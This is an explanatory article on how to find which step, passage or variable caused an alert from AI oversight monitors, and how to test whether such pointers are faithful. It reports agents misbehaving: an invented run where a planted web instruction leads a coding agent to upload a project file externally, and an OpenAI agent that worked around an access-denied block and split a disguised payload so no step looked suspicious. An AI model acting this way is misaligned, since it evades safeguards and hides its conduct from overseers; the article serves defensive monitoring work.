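# Finding which component caused an alert in AI oversight

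## What does an alert leave unsaid, and what would count as its cause?

AI oversight means watching what AI systems do so that people can step in when something goes wrong. Software now does much of the watching because the systems produce far more than people can read. A large company may give AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task by itself) millions of tasks a month. Each task leaves a record, called a run, of the messages, the model's written reasoning, its commands to other software ("tool calls") and their results. A step is one unit of a run, such as a message or a tool call with its result. A monitor is a program or model that scores each input, output or run. When the score passes a threshold, an alert fires, and a person or program has to review it.

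An alert is often little more than a number. A long run can have hundreds of steps, and the number alone doesn't show which of them raised it. A localization method tries to identify the component responsible for the alert, which could be a passage of the input, a step, a tool call, or a feature inside the model. The component it picks is called the pointer. Whether a pointer is right depends on what "responsible" means, and the word has at least three easily confused meanings here.

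### Three common monitors

The easiest monitor to set up is a second language model prompted to read the run and rate how suspicious it looks. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that judge an agent's planned steps, the rating runs from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainty that nothing warrants suspicion, 50 means complete uncertainty, and 100 means certainty that the agent did something unacceptable. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and reports that a graded score does significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when false alarms must stay rare. In that paper's protocol, the software records a 5 if the monitor refuses to answer or gives no valid number, so a 5 can mean either mild suspicion or no rating at all.

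Monitors of this kind usually write some reasoning before the score, so an alert may come with an explanation. That helps, but the same model generates the explanation, which may not describe what caused the score.

A probe can monitor a language model without a second model to read the text. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations and gives a score for some concept, such as harmfulness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states hold. Probes became attractive as monitors because they add little computation to what the monitored model has already done.

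*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors. The probe scores every token and raises an alert at the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of benign validation runs, the probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful stretches in a test set, compared with 72.7 percent for a language-model monitor reading the text.

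This probe raises its alert at an exact token, but the passage that supplied most of the evidence may come well before it. The probe carries a running memory from token to token, so each score reflects earlier tokens as well as the current one. The score crosses the threshold at the token where the accumulated evidence becomes sufficient.

Both of these monitors need some description or examples of bad behaviour. A distance detector needs only examples of normal behaviour. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built one to catch silent failures, runs in which a customer-service agent leaves the task undone without any error message. They record the agent's activations *h* at each step and compare them with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the activations in runs known to have succeeded. The anomaly score of a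 step is

*z* = ‖(*h* − *μ*) / *σ*‖ / √*d*

where *d* is the number of dimensions. Roughly, *z* is the typical number of standard deviations by which the step departs from normal. The whole run then gets the score of its most abnormal step, and the threshold is whatever value a chosen share of the successful runs exceed (10 percent in the main results).

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea inside the model. It measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next, computes how far each change is from normal, and combines these distances into one score. A maximum over steps can be traced to the step that produced it, but this combined score doesn't show which layer was responsible. Both scores measure only how unusual the behavior is. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026)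 notes that standard anomaly detection judges a sample as a whole, so finding the unusual step within an unusual run is a further problem.

### Thresholds, false alarms and rare events

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure these as the miss rate, which is the share of real misbehaviour that goes unflagged, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate. They found a similar trade-off across the 22 language models they tested as monitors, where models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54).

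Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with a single figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good run, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the monitor ranks runs no better than chance, and a value of 1 means it scores every bad run above every good one.

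No threshold enters into this, and Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how far the figure can stray from what an operator would get. A monitor for high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957, yet it caught only 64 percent of them once Gao fixed the threshold for a 5 percent false alarm rate. Another monitor, watching an agent for attacks through planted instructions, had an AUROC of 0.922 and at the same setting caught none of 38 unsafe cases. (Gao treats that second test as too small to settle the matter, since the plan called for at least 40 such cases.)

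Low base rates reduce precision even more. The base rate is how common the bad event is. Suppose the distance detector of Naagarajan and Streif, which has an AUROC of 0.787, checks 10,000 runs, of which 100 are failures. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, it flags 990 of the 9,900 good runs. The precision that Naagarajan and Streif report implies that it also flags about 63 of the failures. A reviewer would then open 1,053 alerts to find 63 failures, a precision of 0.06. If 5 percent of runs failed instead of 1 percent, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 0.25.

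Detectors of hijacked agents show the same pattern. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 percent of runs were under attack. The type of harmless run mattered about as much as the attack rate. Precision was 0.117 when the harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them were difficult.

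Benchmarks tend to hide the problem because they contain far more misbehaviour than real traffic does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this objection and adds that, in practice, review capacity determines the threshold. An operator works out how many runs people can read and sets the false alarm rate to match.

Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. Gao gives the example of a monitor with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after *n* checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40 percent after ten. An innocent run of 12 steps, with a check at each step, would set off an alert 46 percent of the time. Real checks on one run are rarely independent, so the true figure could be lower, but it can't be lower than 5 percent.

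### What it takes to act on a bare score

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. It assigned a category and a severity level and passed suspicious cases to people. The monitor covered more than 99.9 percent of the traffic and checked tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff who were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

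That is fewer than one run in ten thousand, or about seven alerts a day, which a team can read. But the volume is manageable only because the monitor flags so little, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses. Catching more would probably mean flagging more, and a false alarm rate of 1 percent on ten million runs would produce 100,000 alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes public-health reviewers who faced thousands of alerts a day, gave up on them and went back to inspecting the data by hand.

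For each alert, a person has to open the record and find the part that matters. A category and a severity level narrow down what to look for but don't show where it is in the record. A good pointer to the location should shorten the search, although this would need to be tested.

OpenAI's monitoring has since changed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined from inside the company how much agent activity the system covered as of July. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives the resulting estimates. Of the internal traffic from the coding agent Codex, 99.2 percent was eligible for monitoring, as was roughly 75 to 94 percent of other internal agent traffic from the stronger models. By late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company was monitoring in layers, starting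 with probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. In a system like that, the first reader of an alert is often another program, which, like a human reader, has to work out where in the run to look.

Evaluations of monitors mostly test only whether the alert was correct. AutoMonitor-Bench, for example, tests only detection, using 3,010 samples, half with misbehaviour and half without. Yang and colleagues state in their limitations that they do not cover locating the misbehaviour in a passage, attributing it to a trigger, or finding the smallest set of responsible steps.

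One experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that asking a monitor to quote its evidence can change its verdict. In one version of the prompt, monitors had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they reported. On overt safety violations, this lowered the miss rate but sharply increased false alarms. They suspect that having to quote evidence encourages monitors to over-interpret whatever is easy to quote. On sycophancy, where a model bends its answer to suit the user, the requirement helped little, perhaps because such misbehaviour is spread across the context rather than contained in a single passage. The benchmark does not grade whether the quoted passages were the right ones.

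### One run with three causes

An invented run of 12 steps shows what could count as the cause of an alert. A user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. At step 3 the agent opens a web page to look up documentation, and the page contains a planted instruction, which is text put there to steer any AI that reads it. At step 5 the agent adopts a wrong plan to send one of the project's files to an outside address, and at step 9 it uploads the file. The other steps are ordinary work. A language-model monitor reads the finished run and gives it a score of 87, which is above the threshold of 80, so an alert fires.

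One good answer is step 9, because the upload raised the score. This is a claim about the monitor, so one can test it without rerunning the agent, by deleting the upload from the record, having the monitor score the run again, and checking whether the score falls from 87 to below 80. A pointer is faithful if it names what actually moved the score. People who want to check the monitor need this kind of cause. Suppose the score had dropped only when a harmless file name containing the word "password" was removed from step 7. The alert would still have been correct, but by luck, and the monitor's developers would have reason to distrust the next one.

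Someone who has to repair the system will instead name the passage that the agent read at step 3, because the fault began there and the upload is only its symptom. Blocking that one upload leaves the page in place and the agent still prone to obey instructions in pages. Rescoring an edited record is a poor way to find this kind of cause. If the planted instruction were deleted but the upload kept, the monitor might well return 87 again, or even a higher score, since the upload would now look like the agent's own idea.

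The third answer is step 5, the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Step 3 does not qualify because opening the page was sensible, so there was nothing to correct. Step 9 is too late because an agent blocked there still has its plan and may look for another way to carry it out. Tarre's report describes an agent that ran into an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before it settled on an approach within the rules. Anyone who wants to intervene in time, for example by pausing the agent for approval, needs to know about step 5. The test for the decisive step is replay, which means restoring the run to its earlier state, changing the step and letting the agent continue. Replay is a different experiment from rescoring and can give a different answer.

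The same OpenAI case shows why the distinction matters for repairs. The agent visibly disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small pieces. OpenAI traced this behaviour to the wording of the developer prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, and rewrote it. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. An explanation that pointed to the disguised commands would have been faithful if those commands raised the score, but it would not have shown that the prompt needed changing.

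Mixing up the meanings also distorts research results. Naagarajan and Streif asked language models to name the step at which a failed run went wrong. GPT-4o tended to pick an early root cause, while the labels mostly marked the later point where the agent gave up. When the researchers told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, to count the giving-up point as decisive, its accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.85 on one set of runs and from 0.05 to 0.31 on another. Much of what had looked like misreading of the runs came from the models and the labels defining the decisive step differently.

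### Alerts with several causes, or only one kind

Some alerts have no single cause in any of these senses. Naagarajan and Streif counted the errors that annotators marked in TRAIL, a public collection of agent runs, and found more than one in 81.1 percent of its 143 runs, with an average of about four. Causes can also act together. The OpenAI agent split up its payload so that no one step looked like a problem, and a monitor that catches such a run is responding to the combination. Some failures also have no decisive step. In Naagarajan and Streif's main set, replay could verify one in only 66 of 596 failures. A method that must always name exactly one component will name one in these cases too, and its answer will look the same as it does when there is a single cause.

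False alarms are simpler because their only cause is whatever raised the score. Suppose that in the 12-step run the web page had been clean, the user had asked for the upload, and the address had belonged to the user's own company. The monitor might still return 87, presumably because of step 9, and knowing this would help in repairing the monitor. But the run itself would contain no fault to trace and no step that needed correcting. A method for finding origins could still identify the page at step 3, and the reviewer would then search for an instruction that isn't there. With 12 false alerts for every true one, as for the hijacking detector, more than nine in ten alerts are false alarms.

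## How can a single score be divided among the things that produced it?

The easiest scores to divide are sums, because each term shows directly how much it added. Suppose a monitor measures several variables of a run, turns each into a z-score (the number of standard deviations between the value and its normal mean) and adds up the squares. If four variables have z-scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the first variable contributed three quarters of it. The distance detector that Naagarajan and Streif ran on agents' activations works this way within each step, apart from a final division and square root.

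The detector takes the maximum score across steps, which can hide a close runner-up. If step 9 scores 3.2, step 5 scores 3.1 and the threshold is 2.5, the detector points to step 9. But removing step 9 would still leave a score of 3.1, so the alert would still fire.

Many anomaly detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a case and then tries to rebuild it. The anomaly score is the total rebuilding error, which is the exact sum of one error per variable. But these errors can point to the wrong variable. As Takeishi and Kawahara note in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (2020), a normal variable can have a large error when another variable that usually moves with it is abnormal.

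Most scores are not sums, but a sum may approximate them close to a given case. *ACE* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2019) uses such an approximation to explain alerts to security analysts. It makes slightly altered copies of the flagged case, runs the detector on each and fits a linear formula to the results. It then multiplies each variable's weight by its value. A variable with a weight of only 0.01 contributes 10 to a score of 50 if its value is 1,000. Including the value matters in security because a new attack may push up a variable that stayed small in the training data. Finally, the method converts the products into shares with a function that squeezes negative products towards zero but turns a product of exactly zero into 0.69. With products of 10 and 0, the shares are about 94 and 6 percent, so a variable that contributed nothing still receives a share.

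### When two variables normally move together

When the variables behind a score are correlated, it is ambiguous how to divide the score among them. For example, a monitor might record how many files a coding agent changed during a run and how many changes it listed in its report to the user. After scaling, both variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.9, since agents that change more files usually report more changes. In one run, at (2, 0), the agent changed far more files than usual but reported only an average number of changes.

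A standard anomaly score for such data is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation into account. For two variables scaled like this, with correlation *ρ*, its square is

*D*² = (*x*₁² − 2*ρx*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

The point (2, 0) scores 4/0.19 = 21.05. If the data follow a normal distribution, only one ordinary run in a hundred scores above 9.21, so this run would probably set off an alert. A run at (2, 1.8), where the report rises in line with the work, scores only 4.

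There are at least three defensible ways to divide the 21.05. Squaring each z-score separately gives (4, 0), which shows how unusual each value is on its own. This is useful for checking one variable at a time, but the numbers add up to 4, not 21.05, so an analyst who saw only them would wonder why the alert fired.

Another way is to multiply the observed point by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives (10.53, −9.47), and then multiply each entry by the variable's own value, which gives (21.05, 0). These numbers measure how much each variable's departure from its own mean contributed to the score. Resetting the number of changed files to its average would reduce the score to zero. The number of reported changes is already average, so its contribution is zero.

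The Shapley value is a rule for sharing a total among contributors. If a variable left out of the calculation takes whatever value makes the score lowest, the rule assigns 12.5 to the number of files changed and 8.5 to the report. The report looks average on its own, but it now receives a share of the score because an agent that changed so many files should have reported about 1.8 in scaled units. The actual value, 0, is 4.1 standard deviations below that.

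The number of changed files accounts for 4 of the score by itself, and the other 17.05 comes from the mismatch between the two variables. The methods differ only in how they treat the mismatch. Separate z-scores leave it out, the inverse-covariance product assigns all of it to the files changed, and the Shapley value splits it in half. The data don't show which is right. The agent may have changed files it should have left alone, or it may have done legitimate work and left some of it out of the report. A reviewer would want to check both possibilities, which is an argument for the Shapley split of (12.5, 8.5) here.

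### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. The same method can divide a score among the variables that produced it. The variables are added one at a time, and a variable's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when added, taken over all possible orders.

Two variables can be added in two orders. If files changed is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 4, and adding reported changes then raises it from 4 to 21.05. If reported changes is added first, the score stays at 0, and adding files changed then raises it to 21.05. Averaging each variable's contribution over the two orders gives (4 + 21.05)/2 ≈ 12.5 for files changed and (17.05 + 0)/2 ≈ 8.5 for reported changes.

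For *n* variables, let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the variables in the set *S* are present. The Shapley value of variable *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

The case for this rule rests on four properties, or axioms:

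- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full score minus the score with nothing present.
- Symmetry: two variables that always add the same amount get equal shares.
- Dummy: a variable that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each variable's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that no other way of attributing a prediction to its inputs has all four properties. The rule also gives the close runner-up nearly as much credit as the top step. If an absent step counts as 0, the steps that scored 3.2 and 3.1 get shares of 1.65 and 1.55.

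Shapley values can take a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with every variable, from 4,096 for 12 variables to more than a million for 20. Sometimes this work is unnecessary. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) studied sensors whose anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability of their readings. They proved that when the sensors are independent, each one adds the same amount to the score regardless of the order in which the sensors are added. Testing a sensor's Shapley value is then the same as testing that sensor's own score, which takes a single calculation.

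### What "absent" means

The axioms settle the split only after someone has decided what the score is when some variables are missing. A detector needs a value for every variable, so an absent one has to get some replacement. The choice changes the answer for the run at (2, 0):

| An absent variable takes | Score with neither | Only files changed | Only changes reported | Both | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
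| its mean | 0 | 21.05 | 0 | 21.05 | (21.05, 0) |
| the value that minimizes the score | 0 | 4 | 0 | 21.05 | (12.5, 8.5) |
| its usual range of values given the other variable, averaging the score | 2 | 5 | 1 | 21.05 | (11.5, 7.5) |

So the inverse-covariance split is also a Shapley value, with the mean as the replacement. *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) proves this for any number of variables. Computing the shares therefore doesn't take exponential time, because they are an intermediate step in computing the distance.

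Takeishi and Kawahara see problems with averaging over the usual range of values, even though it sounds like the most natural method. The averages are usually intractable, and approximating them is unrealistic when the remaining values are abnormal. The dummy property can also fail, because the shares then depend on how the data are distributed as well as on the score.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser show that the choice of reference point can change which variables are flagged. Their example has five variables, each with mean 0 and a correlation of 0.9 with every other, and the point (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5). The point's squared distance is 44.9, well above the cutoff of 15.09. With the mean as reference, the variables' shares of that distance are 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84, and the procedure flags variables 3, 4 and 5. (The negative share means that moving variable 2 to its mean would, on average,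 raise the squared distance.) With a reference point predicted from the case's other values, which puts every variable between 2.0 and 2.3, the procedure flags variables 1 and 2 instead. The same alert could therefore mean that three values are too high or that two are too low given the rest.

In their simulations with known faulty values, which reference worked better depended on the correlations. With a mix of strong and weak correlations, and faults designed to break them, the predicted reference had a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.55 for the mean. Both found about 55 percent of the faulty values. With weak correlations and faults that only shifted the values, the mean did better, scoring 0.57 against 0.48 on a measure combining precision with the share of faults found.

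The reference can also be a real case. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses integrated gradients, adding up how the score changes along the path from the nearest normal point to the anomaly. On labelled anomalies from building ventilation units and an aircraft, this method made smaller attribution errors than SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling sets of variables, and LIME fits a linear formula around the case, much as ACE does.

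### Interpreting a score versus localizing a fault

Takeishi and Kawahara designed the minimizing rule specifically for anomaly scores. If *e* is the anomaly score and *x* the flagged case, they define

*v*(*S*) = min *e*(*y*), over cases *y* near *x* that agree with *x* on the variables in *S*

In other words, the variables outside *S* get the benefit of the doubt. If the score stays high anyway, the variables in *S* are enough to make the case abnormal. (The worked example drops the restriction to nearby cases.)

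The exact calculation takes a separate minimization for every set of fixed variables. To reduce the computation, the approximate method runs one minimization with nothing fixed and one with each variable fixed alone, then averages those solutions to approximate the rest. It also samples sets instead of going through all of them. For 100 variables, this takes 101 minimizations and 2,248 sampled sets.

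They distinguish between interpreting an anomaly, which attributes the score to the variables that went into it, and localizing it, which finds the variables that are actually abnormal. They argue that rigorous localization requires a physical or causal model of the system, which people often don't have. With a causal graph, one can compute Shapley values on the graph instead. Interpretation can still provide clues about which variables are abnormal, and their experiments measured how good those clues are.

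They altered one variable in an otherwise normal case and checked how highly each method ranked it. A trial counted 1 if the altered variable came top, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. On one dataset with 166 variables, their method averaged 0.95, while ranking the variables by their separate scores averaged 0.06. On a network-intrusion dataset with 10 variables, ranking by separate scores did better, averaging 0.87 to their method's 0.56.

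The two methods could be compared on 12 pairings of a dataset with a detector. The Shapley method did better in six, the separate scores did better in five, and one was a tie. The Shapley method averaged 0.75, against 0.61 for the separate scores, so its main benefit was avoiding the worst failures. Every method did poorly with some detectors, and for one neural detector on data with 274 variables, none averaged above 0.19.

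Blum and colleagues found that Shapley values can identify the wrong sensor as faulty. They simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and tampered only with sensor 2. As the tampering grew, the probability that a Shapley test flagged sensor 1 approached one. A test on sensor 1's own score didn't have this problem.

In the coding agent example, suppose the count of reported changes is correct but a bug has inflated the count of changed files. The minimizing rule still assigns 8.5 to the reported changes. If the bug raised the inflated value from 2 to 4, that share would rise to 34, even though the report had not changed. The share describes the mismatch fairly, but it would mislead a reviewer who took it as evidence of a fault in the report.

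Looking at the other sensor does help when the type of fault is known in advance. In *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) gave the classifier the exact size of the fault and the fact that only sensor 1 could have it. They conclude that the Shapley test is more accurate than the single-sensor test when the correlation is close to 1 and less accurate when it is close to −1. The conclusion about negative correlations must be a mistake, because reversing the sign of sensor 2's readings makes a positive correlation negative without changing what they reveal about sensor 1. The error rate therefore has to be the same for both signs. For a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8, a noise level of 2 and a fault of size 3, their formulas imply error rates of about 0.12 for the Shapley test and 0.23 for the single-sensor test.

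### The smallest correction

An alternative to dividing the score is to find the smallest correction to the inputs that would make the case normal. For the coding agent, the shortest correction in straight-line distance lowers the files changed by 0.39 and raises the reported changes by 0.33, which brings the squared distance down to the cutoff of 9.21. But if "smallest" means the smallest total of the absolute changes, the best correction is to lower the files changed by 0.68 and leave the report alone. The result therefore also depends on a choice, in this case how to measure the size of a correction, but it is easier to act on than a share of a score.

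Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, developed the idea for models that predict a number, such as a building's electricity use. An anomaly is a case where the observed value *y* is far from the prediction *f*(*x*). Their method finds the correction *δ* to the inputs that minimizes

[*y* − *f*(*x* + *δ*)]² / 2*σ*² + (*λ*/2) Σ*δᵢ*² + *ν* Σ|*δᵢ*|

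where *σ* is the usual size of the prediction error near this case. The first term is small when the corrected inputs would have predicted what actually happened. The other two keep the correction small and set most of its entries to zero, with *λ* and *ν* controlling how strongly. The method only has to query the model, so it works without the training data or access to the model's internals.

They argue that Shapley values and LIME suit this task poorly because both explain the prediction and ignore how far the observed value was from it. In a test on an artificial function, they compared an observation above the prediction with one below it. Shapley values and LIME gave the same explanation for both, even when applied to the difference between prediction and observation, while likelihood compensation gave corrections in opposite directions. A longer follow-up, *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*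 (2023), extends the criticism to integrated gradients and describes all three methods as "deviation-agnostic". The objection doesn't apply to Takeishi and Kawahara's method, because it divides the anomaly score itself, and a score such as squared prediction error already depends on the observed value.

On house-price data with 13 variables, computing exact Shapley values took about an hour per case on a laptop, while likelihood compensation took several seconds. The Shapley values were also unstable. When Idé and colleagues resampled the data, the three largest varied by 35.3 percent relative to their mean.

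They also tried the method on a month of hourly energy data from an office building in India. Around Thursday 19 October, it picked out the time of day and the variables that mark Saturdays and Sundays, because the building was using electricity as if it were a weekend. The 19th was a national holiday, and the model had no holiday calendar. Nothing was wrong with the building, and the correction showed what the model was missing, which is what a reviewer needs to know about a false alarm.

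### Reading the explanation off the score

A detector can also produce its explanation as a by-product of scoring. The detector in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) examines the data along each variable separately and along 1,024 random directions, each a weighted combination of the variables. For every direction, it measures how far a case lies from the median and counts only the excess over what normal data would produce. The score is essentially a weighted sum of these excesses. Diop calls the directions in which a case stands out "witnesses".

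The method calculates a variable's share by adding up one term for each witness. Each term is the witness's contribution to the score, multiplied by the size of the variable's weight in that direction and by the variable's distance from its own median. The detector has already computed all these quantities. For the agent at (2, 0), the whole share would go to the files changed because the number of reported changes is at its median, even though the run stands out most in directions that contrast the two variables.

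Diop tested the explanations on artificial anomalies in which the altered variables were known. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that an altered variable gets a larger share of the score than an unaltered one. When the alteration shifted individual variables, the witness method reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for SHAP and 0.59 for LIME. When it broke the correlations between variables but left each value looking nearly normal, the figures fell to 0.66, 0.63 and 0.50. Chance is 0.5, so none of the methods found the altered variables reliably in the second test.

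On 33 real datasets, Diop replaced the variables with the largest shares with their medians and measured how quickly the score fell, then put them back and measured how quickly it recovered. On a scale where random shares get about 0, the witness method averaged 0.63, SHAP 0.52 and LIME 0.34. This test is one way to check whether a split is faithful, but it may favour the witness method, which also measures from the median.

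The witness method takes far less computation than SHAP or LIME. For each explanation, SHAP queried the detector 9,745 times and took 230 milliseconds, LIME queried it 600 times and took 19 milliseconds, and the witness method made no extra queries and took 0.04 milliseconds. A monitor that is itself a language model has to read the run again for every query, so thousands of queries per alert would rarely be practical. The witness method doesn't work for such a monitor, because a language model's rating isn't a sum over known directions.

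## How can one test whether a pointer is faithful to the monitor?

A pointer is faithful to a monitor if it names what moved the monitor's score, even when the monitor was wrong about the run. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*. They planted a wrong answer, C, in the data attached to a multiple-choice question. The model under observation noticed it, wrote that its own analysis gave B, and answered B. The monitor still flagged the run for relying on the planted answer. If the passage about the planted answer caused the alert, a pointer to that passage is faithful, even though the passage shows the model rejecting that answer.

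So a test of faithfulness doesn't require knowing what really went wrong in the run. It requires the monitor, the record and a way to edit the record. If *s*(*R*) is the score of run *R*, and *s*(*R* − *C*) is the score after someone removes component *C*, the effect of *C* is the drop

Δ(*C*) = *s*(*R*) − *s*(*R* − *C*)

A faithful pointer names a component whose drop is large compared with the drops for other components.

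### Removing the named part, or keeping nothing else

The 12-step run from earlier scored 87 against a threshold of 80. Suppose removing the upload at step 9 lowers the score to 41, while removing any other single step leaves it between 82 and 88. The alert then depended on step 9, and a pointer to step 9 passes the removal test.

The keep-only test instead strips the record down to the user's request and step 9 and has the monitor score what is left. A score of 83 would mean the upload is enough to raise an alert by itself, while a score of 60 would mean the alert also depended on something else in the run.

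Both tests are worth running because each can miss causes that the other finds. If two passages would each set off the alert alone, removing only one doesn't stop the alert, but each passes the keep-only test. If the monitor reacts only to two passages together, as it might with the payload that OpenAI's agent assembled in pieces, neither passes the keep-only test, but removing either one stops the alert.

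Both tests also need a comparison with a random part. Any deletion shortens the run, and a language model's scores vary a little anyway, so a drop means little unless it is compared with the drop from deleting a random step of similar length and type. In a run of 12 steps, a random pointer would pick the step with the largest drop one time in 12, or about four times over 50 such alerts. A method that succeeds in 30 of the 50 is clearly tracking the monitor.

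Without such a comparison, one can overlook how well guesswork can score. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that keeps only the highest-ranked components of a language model and measures how much of its behaviour survives. A random ranking still scores about 0.25, because part of the score comes from settings that keep more than half of the components.

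### When the edit makes the record abnormal

The main difficulty is that editing a record may make it abnormal in a new way. If someone deletes a tool call but leaves its result, a language-model monitor might classify that as tampering and raise its score. A strange edit can also raise a distance detector's score, whatever the edit removed.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods for image classifiers on over 2,000 photographs. Their deletion test replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how fast the classifier's output falls. Which method looked best depended heavily on what replaced the pixels, such as a fixed value, a local average or random noise.

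They prove that this happens even for a linear model. Suppose a monitor's score is 5 times the number of blocked commands plus the number of network requests, and a run has 2 blocked commands and 30 requests, for a score of 40. Setting the blocked commands to zero lowers the score by 10, and setting the requests to zero lowers it by 30, so the requests look more important. But one extra blocked command raises the score by 5 and one extra request raises it by only 1, so by this measure the blocked commands look more important. An operator who wants to know why this run scored 40 needs the first comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who presents Shapley values state which kind of replacement they used.

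The image version of the keep-only test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels back. The ranking of methods was much steadier in this test, but for a bad reason: Picard and colleagues found that methods earned 80 percent of their score while the image was still far from normal. The classifier even made confident predictions for most kinds of fully blanked image. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and left the image looking normal to the classifier. They propose computing a replacement image for each classifier that produces almost no activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer, and they report that this balances these two goals better.

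For text records, an easy precaution is to make the same edit in runs that never raised an alert. If replacing a step with a neutral placeholder raises the score of such a run from 12 to 30, the placeholder itself probably adds to the score, and a fall from 87 to 75 in the flagged run may understate how much the step contributed. One can also try several edits (deletion, a placeholder, a harmless step copied from another run) and rely only on results that hold for all of them.

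Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy in 2019. They removed the pixels that a method ranked highest from every image, retrained the classifier on the edited images and measured how much accuracy it lost. The retrained classifier has learned from edited images, so their strangeness can't explain the loss. Many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. But the retrained classifier is a different model and may have learned to use the remaining evidence. The test therefore shows whether the removed pixels held information that was unavailable elsewhere, but not whether the original classifier relied on them. Retraining a large language-model monitor for every method under test would also take a lot of compute.

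### Scrambling the monitor

Some explanations look sensible but hardly depend on the model. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check for this, which also began with image classifiers. They progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputed the explanations. Some methods still highlighted much the same pixels, so their explanations reflected the image rather than what the network had learned.

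This check can expose a bad method, but it is easy to pass. In *READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video classifiers, randomizing the weights substantially changed the output of every real method. Only dummy methods included as controls failed, such as one that always points at the centre of the frame. Yet the centre dummy got a substantial score for locating the right region, presumably because people tend to film what matters in the middle. A rule that always picks the last tool call in a run could also score well without using any information about the monitor.

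An operator who can only access the monitor through a company's interface can't scramble the monitor's weights. As a rough substitute, the operator can give the same run to another monitor that scores it very differently. If the pointer stays the same, it may not depend much on either monitor.

### Planting a cause and repeating the method

A tester can check a method's faithfulness by planting a known cause. The tester takes a run that the monitor scores at 15, inserts a suspicious step, such as a command that reads a stored password, and has the monitor score the run again. If the score rises to 85, the inserted step caused the rise, and a faithful method should name it. If the score stays at 15, the run can't be used to test the method, however suspicious the step looks to a person. The experiments that altered one variable and checked whether a method found it test only localization unless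 the tester also confirms that the alteration changed the score.

The planted cause should appear in different positions across tests, so that a method can't succeed by always naming the same place. Even then, a method that finds planted causes may still fail on real alerts, because a planted cause is usually more blatant than real misbehaviour, and a real alert may have several causes.

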